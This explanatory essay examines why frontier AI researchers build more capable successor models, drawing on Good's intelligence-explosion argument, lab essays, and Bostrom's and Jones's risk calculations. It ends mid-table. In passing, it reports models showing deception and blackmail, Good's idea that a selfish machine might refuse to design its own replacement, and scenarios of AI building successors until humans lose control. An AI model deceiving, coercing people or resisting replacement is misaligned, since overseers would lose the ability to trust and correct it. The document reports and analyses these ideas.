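# Why frontier AI researchers build more capable successor systems, and how they describe it

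## What a successor system is and how researchers' motives can be known

Frontier AI researchers design, train and test the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Most of them work for a handful of companies called frontier labs, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. A lab trains a model (a very large program that has learned from data how to write, reason and act on a computer), sells access to it, and starts work on a stronger one. Many of these researchers expect serious harm from this work. Jasmine Sun, a writer who has interviewed lab researchers off the record, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that it is not unusual for them to see something like a 10% chance of AI killing everybody. They give quite different reasons for continuing to build it.

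### Two meanings of "successor"

Those reasons often depend on which of two meanings "successor" has. A successor model is the next, more capable system in a line, as GPT-4 was to GPT-3. A successor to humanity is an AI, or a civilisation of AIs, that takes humanity's place in deciding the future. Someone can want either without wanting the other. Everyone who trains frontier models is trying to produce a successor model. Sun describes successionism, the view that it would be good or at least acceptable for AI to take humanity's place, as a niche opinion among them.

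The meanings of "successor" are easily confused because successor models could bring about a successor to humanity. If each model does more of the work of designing the next, people may have less and less say in the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much of its own development work the company has passed to its model Claude, warns that faults in today's models could compound "as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood "until we lose control of them". The successors in this sentence start as new versions of a product and end as systems that nobody controls, which is most of what it takes to be a successor to humanity. The sentence leaves out several steps in between: the new model has to inherit the fault, the tests have to miss it, and people have to be unable to switch the model off.

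Anthropic describes this as a danger and as one possible outcome among several, so the sentence does not state a plan. But a hasty reader could conclude that a lab which "builds successors" means to replace the human race, or that someone who looks forward to "our successors" only wants a better chatbot. It helps to ask each time what the successor would succeed.

### Good's "last invention"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Some writers require the ability of an average adult and others that of a leading expert, so two researchers who disagree about when AGI will arrive may mean different things by the term. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, which doesn't guarantee that the system is good, since developers can intend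 harm.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training more capable AI systems, which do the same in turn. Anthropic reserves the phrase for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. It says it has not reached that point and that the outcome "is not inevitable". A lab can go part of the way through handover, in which people pass tasks, then direction, then final authority to AI systems. A company whose model writes the code has handed over tasks. If the model also picks which experiments to run, the company has handed over direction, and if no person can overrule the model, it has handed over final authority too.

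The argument behind much of this vocabulary comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

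Quotations tend to omit that condition. Gizmodo describes the argument as one that discussions of AI rarely leave out, but prints the familiar short form, which ends just before the condition. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints the whole passage. Good promises an end to the need for human inventors only if somebody has solved the problem of control, which later writers would call alignment, but the short form makes his promise seem unconditional.

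The weakest step in the argument is the one from a single better machine to an intelligence explosion. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or might need more chips and electricity than anyone has. Critics such as François Chollet, an AI researcher cited in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), expect such limits to prevent any rapid escape from human control. Good also considered a ceiling in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a little more money. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Human scientists "might have to take a back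 seat". He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling would stop this, and guessed that it would all happen by 1978. He was badly wrong about the date, which is a reason for caution about forecasts in this field, though the argument itself does not include a date.

Good remarked that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, a difficulty that later writing often skips, and suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. He also wanted only one such machine to exist eventually, under United Nations control. Like Turing before him, he was thinking about who would be in charge afterwards as well as about engineering. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, places Good's first version of the argument, from 1959, directly after Turing's 1951 remark that people should at some stage expect the machines "to take control". The idea that successor models might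 eventually take humanity's place therefore predates every company now training them.

### Who builds and who decides

In the spring of 2026, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded, went to trial in Oakland, California. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) that the trial showed how far the future of AI still depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures". Sun told 80,000 Hours that the technical staff are a small group too, and that so few people have the skills that labs offer packages of around $100 million to poach researchers from one another. She thinks this makes personal beliefs unusually important, and gives the example of DeepMind, now Google's lab. In its early days, DeepMind was running out of money because investors would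 not back scientists with no product and no business plan. Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund rescued it by investing millions of dollars, simply because he believed AGI ought to be possible.

Within a lab, executives decide how much to spend on the next model, whom to sell it to and when to release it. Researchers choose and run the experiments that make it more capable. Safety staff study alignment, test new models for dangerous abilities and build safeguards. Many safety staff are researchers by training, and some joined to reduce the danger from systems they would rather nobody built. Their work also makes it easier for the lab to put its next model on sale, so safety and capability work are less separate in practice than in job titles.

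The essays of a few chief executives therefore cannot establish the motives of a few thousand employees. Investors and start-up founders do not speak for the labs either, although outsiders often group them together as Silicon Valley. Sun found that "doomer", a mocking word for people who fear catastrophe from AI, works as an insult mainly among investors and start-up people, and less so in the labs, where many people with that fear work.

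### Evidence on motive

A stated reason is the reason a person gives for what they do. Their motive is what actually leads them to do it, and they may hide it, play it down or be unaware of it. Both matter here, but the evidence is much better on stated reasons.

Public essays and company reports set out the reasoning at length, under the name of a person or company that readers can later hold to account. But the writers are also addressing investors, regulators and possible recruits, and they choose which reasons to print. Anthropic, for example, says that an effective slowdown would likely be good, but that a slowdown that merely let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic may believe this, but a company with no intention of slowing down could publish the same paragraph, so readers cannot judge its sincerity from the text alone.

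Anonymous interviews remove some of the pressure to please an employer, but they introduce other distortions. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, and those who agreed to talk may differ from those who didn't. Outsiders can't check the quotations with the speakers, who may be showing off because they risk nothing. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for 80,000 Hours, asked whether the more nihilistic remarks Sun reports were just posturing and edgy humour. Sun partly agreed. She said that talk of a "permanent underclass", made up of everyone who owns no share of the AI economy when wages collapse, is in many ways a joke. But she has had many conversations with young workers who took or sought jobs at AI labs because they feared ending up in it. Such jokes can therefore be decent evidence of what worries people, even if they are poor evidence of what people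 literally believe.

Surveys reach more people and put the same question to each, but the answers depend on the wording, on who replies, and on how well people know themselves. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If people misjudge their output, which an outsider could at least try to measure, they may well also misjudge why they do the work, and no outsider can correct them on that.

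Court records can include private writing that a company essay would probably leave out. Musk accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of turning a charity into a business to get rich, and his lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal. In 2017 Brockman wrote in it, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake in the company was now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The journal entry shows that he was thinking about money, but not that money was his only motive or that he would have acted differently for less of it.

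Lawyers also choose what the court sees. OpenAI, in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), accused Musk of cherry-picking from the journal. It gave an example in which his filing presented him as wanting OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic", while a longer extract showed him discussing its conversion into a corporation. OpenAI was a party to the case and chose its extracts too. The verdict did not settle which account of anyone's motives was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reported, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground. Trials of this sort also produce evidence mainly about founders and billionaires, and next to nothing about ordinary research scientists.

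The remaining evidence is what researchers do, such as taking a job, staying in it, resigning, giving up shares or speaking out. Acts are harder to fake than words because they require some sacrifice, but one act can fit several motives. Sun describes a worried Anthropic researcher who reasons that rivals would carry on regardless, that someone careful had better be involved, and that "might as well get my bag", meaning the money. Any of these reasons would keep the researcher in the job. Leaving is also hard to interpret. Musk broke with OpenAI and accused it of betraying its mission, which looks like principle, but he also owns a competitor, and OpenAI told the court that he was suing to help that competitor.

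No single source on this list can establish a motive, but some combinations come close. A remark that embarrasses the speaker deserves more weight than one that flatters them, and a sacrifice deserves more than either. When a private note, an anonymous conversation and a sacrifice all suggest the same motive, the inference is fairly strong, because each would be misleading for a different reason. Five essays by executives with similar interests are little better evidence than one, because those interests could bias all five in the same way.

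### Five positions

The reasons that researchers and executives give fall into five broad positions. The positions differ on whether more capable AI would be good and whether anyone is really choosing to build it.

- Some build for benefit and discovery: they expect advanced AI to cure diseases, make goods cheap and answer scientific questions, and they think this worth the risk.
- Others say that someone else will build it anyway, an argument that combines technological determinism (the belief that technology follows a path human choices cannot much alter) with replaceability (the claim that if one person or company stops, another will do the same work).
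- A small group would welcome, or at least not mind, a successor to humanity, because they think more intelligent beings more deserving or simply more interesting.
- Advocates of handover by choice want people to pass AI research, and perhaps later more than research, to AI systems deliberately and under conditions that people set.
- Those who want to slow or stop hold that developers can and should hold back, and they act on this by refusing the work, leaving it, or arguing for restraint from inside a lab.

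## Building for human benefit and for discovery

The reason Jasmine Sun heard most often from lab researchers was the hope of benefiting people, and the best-known labs all include this hope in their mission statements. Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. OpenAI's is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic more cautiously says it wants the world to make a safe transition to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. DeepMind's statement is about building AI, while the other two are about how AI turns out and could be read as implying that the technology is coming whatever these companies do.

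### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it has had to state its mission every year in a public tax return, and outsiders can date the changes. According to Rosa Del Mar (2026), a set of online notes on those returns, OpenAI's aim in 2016 was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, without needing to make a financial return. In 2018 it dropped a passage about being part of a larger community and openly sharing its plans and capabilities. In 2022 it added the word "safely". In OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), the return for 2023, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

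The 2024 return, released in November 2025, has neither phrase. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the change and pointed out that it coincided with OpenAI's conversion into a business increasingly focused on profit. Fortune (2026) reported that "safely" had been in every earlier return, so removing it would have ended a founding promise. The report seems to be mistaken, since the 2016 wording in Rosa Del Mar does not include the word.

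OpenAI's 2018 charter stated the mission in almost the same words as the new tax return and then discussed safety at length, so the missing word "safely" is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI cares less about safety. The removal of the phrase about being free of the need for a financial return is more telling, because investors now take a share of OpenAI's profits and the company could hardly keep making that claim.

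### What Amodei and Altman promise

Mission statements are vague about the benefit. The fullest descriptions come from two chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei writes that he works on the risks of AI largely because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. He thinks most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be. The essay describes his hopes for biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace, and work and meaning. These hopes depend on what he calls "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He also calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and argues that it could achieve about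 a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade.

Amodei published a darker companion piece, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings, but the warnings are severe. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million AI geniuses appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. They might have hostile aims of their own. Terrorists might use them to cause mass destruction, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even peaceful ones could put huge numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change could destabilise societies in ways nobody has foreseen. Amodei rejects the claim that first principles show AI will inevitably, or even probably, turn on people. But he thinks the danger is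 real and hard to deal with, and he notes that researchers have already seen behaviours such as deception and blackmail. He still says that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

Amodei calls the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", and writes that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". In the second phrase he doesn't name who is handing over the power, although his own company is one of the few candidates. But he treats how the passage ends as almost entirely a matter of choice, and makes many proposals for governments, companies and the rich. The essay therefore discusses how to build powerful AI well much more than whether to build it.

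Altman (2025) is more cheerful in *The Gentle Singularity*. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of the electricity that runs it. People might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. He admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and that a small fault in a system with hundreds of millions of users can do a great deal of harm. His plan is to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. He doesn't mention extinction or a lasting loss of control. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be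 not fine".

The benefits described in these two essays would be a weak reason to build a successor model if today's models could deliver them. The argument for a successor is that the pace of research limits nearly everything else people want, including cures, cheaper energy and better materials, and that a more capable model speeds up all research at once, including research on AI. Altman thinks faster AI research may be the most important thing about advanced AI, because a lab that could do ten years of research in a year, or in a month, would reach every other goal sooner. If he is right, a researcher who wants to cure Alzheimer's disease might do more good by improving the next model than by working on Alzheimer's. The argument is weaker where the obstacle is something other than thinking. A drug trial, for example, takes years because doctors have to wait to see what happens to the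 patients.

### The gamble as a calculation

Whether Amodei's good odds are good enough depends on what success is worth. For example, a person with 40 years left to live might consider a gamble that carries a 10% chance of immediate death and otherwise lengthens their life. The gamble breaks even when 0.9 times the new remaining lifespan equals 40 years, which happens at about 44.4 years (40/0.9). Accepting raises the person's life expectancy if success would add more than about 4.4 years.

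*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies the same reasoning to everyone now alive, with a far larger possible gain. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would let medicine keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07% a year. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average, instead of about 40. The largest risk of death worth taking for that gain is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, it would be 1 − 40/60, or a third. This conclusion is surprising because Bostrom, a philosopher, did much to spread fear of the technology with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. He thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is wrong, since a player who puts the gun down is safe.

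The 97% figure is a claim about averages. Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A launch that killed 97 of every hundred people and gave the other three 1,400 years each would therefore pass the same test, with an average of 42 years per person, though hardly anyone would call it a good outcome for humanity.

Most people are also risk-averse about their own lives. Few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, even though the expected number of years is the same as if they declined. Bostrom accounts for this by counting each additional year slightly less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics research. For the person with 40 years left, this adjustment raises the break-even lifespan from 44.4 years to about 46 for a 10% risk, and from 80 to about 102 for the coin toss. With a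 lifespan of 1,400 years, the gain is so large that the adjustment lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%.

The risk can also change, because safety researchers may reduce it if they have more time. In Bostrom's timing model, each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. If *m0* is the yearly death rate before launch, *m1* the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, his formula implies that waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above (*m0* − *m1*)/(*m0* + *r*). He sets *m0* at 2.5%, or one death per 40 people each year. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the threshold is about 19%. A world facing a 50% risk should then wait a little over nine years, and a world facing a 10% risk should launch at once.

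But an annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the next few years. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the people alive. Using that rate in the formula lowers the threshold to about 6%, and the world facing a 10% risk should then wait about five years instead of launching now.

Bostrom refines his analysis in many ways, and in most versions the best delay is months or a few years. He would move quickly until AGI is possible, then pause before full deployment, because he expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

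### Wealth, long life and future generations

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached more cautious results by considering money as well as lifespan. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. He calls these risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see what matters. An American values a year of life at about six times a year's spending, and this ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. Jones shows that people should keep using the AI until the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

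How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as they get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing (log utility), they should run it for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, with a risk aversion of 2 (log utility is 1), they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, even with log utility.

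Jones then replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when AI is adopted, and asks how large that risk could be before people should reject AI. He also supposes that AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy in his model from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
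| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The bottom rows show that prosperity alone justifies little risk. With risk aversion of 3, even infinite wealth justifies at most a 2.6% chance of extinction, because a person can enjoy only so much. Longer life raises the acceptable risk to about a quarter, since the gain and the possible loss are then both measured in years of life. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mostly on medicine, and the abundant energy and new gadgets Altman describes add little to it. Jones also points out that people on low incomes would reasonably accept more risk than the rich, who have less to gain.

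Small changes in such models can reverse the advice. Houlden (2024) extended *The A.I. Dilemma* to work out when it would be best to pause AI. In August 2025, the post was corrected because the original code had an error. With the error fixed, pausing is best in some cases where it was not in the original results.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist, and Jones discounts the future fairly heavily. Haste is much harder to defend if later generations count in full. Suppose that a ten-year delay would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, and that AI would otherwise have prevented every death in those ten years. About 620 million people would die because of the delay, and the lower risk of extinction would save, on average, 5% of the 8.2 billion people alive today, or 410 million. Among people alive today, the delay would therefore lose more lives than it saves.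 But if another 100 billion people would be born if humanity survives, the delay would also save 5 billion of them on average and do them almost no harm, so it would save far more lives than it loses.

This is a much stronger argument against hurrying than against ever building superintelligence, because later generations would also enjoy the benefits. Jones finds that if AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more. If AI also permanently halves death rates, he finds that the acceptable risk rises above 90% when the future counts for almost as much as the present. That second result is hard to believe. It relies partly on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for the difference could lower the acceptable risk.

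### Deciding for everyone else

These calculations all concern what a single decision-maker should do on behalf of humanity, but nobody has appointed one. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery, but a patient chooses whether to have an operation, whereas a small number of people at a few companies are making this decision and exposing everyone else to the risk. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written on AI risk for years, finds the position of both Bostrom and Amodei "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, observes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone on whether Häggström will live to 65.

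People also have different amounts to lose. By the simple calculation, someone with eight years left breaks even on a 10% risk if success gives them 8.9 years, while a child with 70 years left needs nearly 78. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable do. He also says that people who take part in a successful launch might gain an outsized share of the profit and glory. If so, a gamble that is worthwhile for the builders may not be worthwhile for the public, whose lives they are also risking.

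Requiring everyone's consent to build superintelligence would be too strict, because one refusal could stop it and the acceptable risk would be zero. No country gets unanimous agreement to its roads or power stations, which kill some people who never agreed to them. But governments approve such risks after public debate, courts can award damages, and voters can remove the government. The objection is most convincing as a demand for that kind of authority, which no lab has. Amodei accepts part of the objection. He expects that governments will have to bind the companies to some extent, and he has since called on the whole industry to slow down.

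Defenders of building superintelligence reply that people also die while it is delayed. They argue that the 170,000 people who die each day didn't consent to the delay, and that a government that bans superintelligence decides for them just as a lab that builds it does. Critics who speak as if doing nothing were safe have no answer to this argument, but it assumes that cures would arrive soon after superintelligence. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. He also accepts that an effective anti-ageing treatment from any other source, including more specialised AI, could make it sensible to postpone AGI for decades.

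The two mistakes also differ in whether they can be corrected. People who delay too long can still change course, although too late for those who died in the meantime, but after an extinction nobody is left to do so. Even a correct calculation would not settle who may act on it, just as a surgeon who is right that a patient needs an operation still needs the patient's consent.

### Curiosity

Some people build AI mainly to find out whether they can, whatever the likely consequences. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave the classic description of this motive in 1954, at a US Atomic Energy Commission hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. He said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He was explaining how resistance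 to the hydrogen bomb, including his own, had faded once physicists found an elegant design for it in 1951. In context, the remark is closer to an admission about how scientists' judgement fails, though people often quote it as a boast.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, made a similar admission in 2015. Raffi Khatchadourian reported it in *The Doomsday Invention*, his New Yorker profile of Bostrom. At a meeting in London, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

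Hinton's remark is better evidence of motive than any mission statement, because it was unflattering and he chose not to rely on the respectable reasons he had ready. But he is one man, and he thought at the time that human-level AI was decades away, so the danger may have felt remote. Researchers who say the same today would be admitting to something worse, because AI systems already do much of their coding and the danger is harder to see as remote.

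A milder form of the excitement appears in the leaders' own writing. Altman writes that "we are about to find out" how far AI can go beyond human intelligence, and he describes OpenAI as a superintelligence research company "before anything else". In the same essay he promises cures and abundance, and he may well be moved by both the discovery and the benefits. As long as the next model is interesting as well as useful, curiosity and the wish to help lead to the same work, so an observer can't easily tell them apart. They would lead to different choices if the most useful work were dull, such as spending five years getting existing models into hospitals. They would also differ if the most useful choice were to let a more careful lab make the discovery first, since a person who wanted only the benefit wouldn't much mind who made it.

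Hinton has since partly moved away from his 2015 answer. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous. He no longer did, and part of him regretted his life's work. After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but feared the result might be systems more intelligent than people that eventually take control. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

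## Building because someone else will

Hinton felt regret about his work and consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Other AI builders make the broader claim that advanced AI is inevitable, a belief Jasmine Sun also reports among lab researchers. They may mean any of three things. The fixed-path claim is that technologies arrive in much the same order whatever anyone decides. The competition claim is that companies and countries that turn down a powerful technology lose out to those that adopt it, until everyone has adopted it. The replaceability claim is that if one researcher or lab stops, another will do the same work.

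One of these can be true without the others. If a world government ran the only AI project on Earth and had a thousand qualified applicants for every job, each researcher would be replaceable, but the government would have no rival and could cancel the project at any time. If two countries were racing each other and each depended on a few scientists whom nobody could replace, competition would be fierce, but a handful of resignations could decide the race.

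### A fixed path

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend the boldest form of the fixed-path claim. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. They write for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all human work. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported the angry reception when Besiroglu announced the start-up.

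Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on examples of simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed similar technologies and institutions without contact. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies, though Aztec and European civilisations had developed separately for over 10,000 years. For AI, they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

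Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that a single inventor rarely matters much. It is weaker evidence about whole societies, because Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial economies that wanted cheap aluminium and knew the same chemistry. The sample is also biased, because nobody can count the feasible inventions that were never pursued.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, answers with cases in which people could have developed a technology further but didn't. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. The Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, refrigerators run on electricity instead of gas because of the electricity industry's influence over consumers decades ago. Barnett and colleagues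 might reply that the Spanish arrived with wheels, and the Aztecs' way of doing without them did not last. Drago objects that any technology turns up somewhere given unlimited time, so the claim that a technology is inevitable can never be wrong if it has no deadline.

Drago also thinks choices brought modern AI forward by decades. Google published the design behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT though most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. He notes that experts' forecasts for AGI have shortened greatly since 2020, but this shows that progress surprised the experts, which could also happen on a fixed path. Cheap computing probably matters more than he allows. Once there is enough of it, any graduate student can try ideas that a famous lab missed, so those choices seem more likely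 to have brought AI forward by a few years than by a few decades.

Barnett and colleagues argue that the United States could nearly give up on nuclear power because it had substitutes, such as coal and gas. They say nobody clones people because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and has been feasible for only about a generation. They therefore narrow their claim, saying that people cannot forgo a technology offering "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They expect full automation to offer such advantages because an AI tool still needs a person to use it. A cleaner with a better vacuum can clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This is a reasonable prediction about AI, but it now depends on competition rather than on a fixed order of discovery.

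Barnett and colleagues also concede that delay may be possible, and say that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. That choice matters because, in Bostrom's timing model, a delay of a few years can prevent or cause a great many deaths. Some labs did pause training for weeks in 2026. Barnett and colleagues evidently care about timing themselves, since they want automation soon so that people now alive get the medical cures. But automating sooner could also be worse for other reasons, and whoever hastens automation shares responsibility for the result, even if it was inevitable.

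The essay closes by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this absurd, and compares it to Marx writing a pamphlet to start a revolution he considered a law of history. A person can hurry along something that would happen anyway, so the invitation isn't quite a contradiction. But Mechanize would have no reason to hire engineers if it thought their decisions didn't affect even the timing. In *Human agency at stake*, a LessWrong contributor takes a position between the two, accepting that automation is inevitable but arguing that this inevitability is not what curtails human agency.

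### Competition

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offers a more careful explanation of why societies end up with technologies they did not want. He told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that when he studied technological determinism as an academic, most scholars in his field treated the idea as a straw man. They studied in detail how people designed things such as bicycles, and found rival visions, dead ends and real choices. Dafoe thinks they looked too closely to see the larger pattern. He compares them to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones, and dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the sea rises and falls with the moon.

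Dafoe explains technological determinism through military and economic competition. When a new technology appears, most groups can ignore it. But if one group adopts it and grows richer or stronger, its neighbours eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. Older critics of determinism said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that competition "forces us through".

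Dafoe's clearest case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them to stop making guns, and Japan stayed feudal for about 200 years. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived in steamships, showed what his cannons could do, and promised to come back with more. After 15 years of upheaval, Japan had a government determined to learn everything it could about Western industry. He concludes that Japan's choice lasted only as long as the West chose not to force it to change.

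The two hundred years in Japan's story, however, might encourage people who want another ten years to work on alignment. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea gave Japan a freedom that a country on the Asian steppe would not have had. AI companies have no such protection from one another. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in the modern era, though he thinks governments still act on the fear of falling behind an adversary.

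Competition can force everyone to adopt AI only if the technology benefits whoever adopts it, the benefit comes soon enough to hurt rivals who hold back, and the rivals can't agree to hold back together. A model that writes software cheaply may well meet the first two conditions. A superintelligence that its makers can't control fails the first, because it would endanger them along with everyone else. Competition could still lead them to build it if they misjudged the danger, or if every step before the final, fatal one made money.

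Dafoe's theory allows for this outcome. In his thesis he placed environmental selection above military and economic selection, because a civilisation can defeat all its rivals and still fail if its way of life cannot last. Later civilisations may learn from such a failure if it is local, but if everyone has adopted the same technology, there may be no later civilisation to learn from it.

Dafoe still thinks individuals can matter. He moved from a research institute to DeepMind because he thinks that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people involved. Some critics complain that talk of inevitability leaves citizens unable to imagine alternatives. Dafoe answers that people who want to change history need to know where their efforts will have lasting effects and where the system will cancel them out. On this view, competition may determine whether AI gets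 built, but not how, when or by whom.

### A careful lab at the front

Anthropic argues that it does good by building frontier AI, even though it thinks the technology could be one of the most dangerous in history. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants its model to have, the company admits that this position is peculiar and calls it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

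Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fuller argument. Some dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how faults and remedies change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from studying them. This research is expensive. Anthropic now describes commercial success as central to its mission, because sales fund work on frontier models and give the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

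In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that safety-minded research might hasten the arrival of dangerous systems. To illustrate how much depends on whether it does, suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if a careful lab leads and 20% if a careless one does, and that each is equally likely to lead. Another careful lab is deciding whether to join the race.

| What the new lab does | Chance that a careful lab leads | Risk if a careful lab leads | Risk if a careless lab leads | Total risk |
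|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Joins, without speeding up the race | 60% | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Joins, and speeds up the race | 60% | 7% | 22% | 13% |

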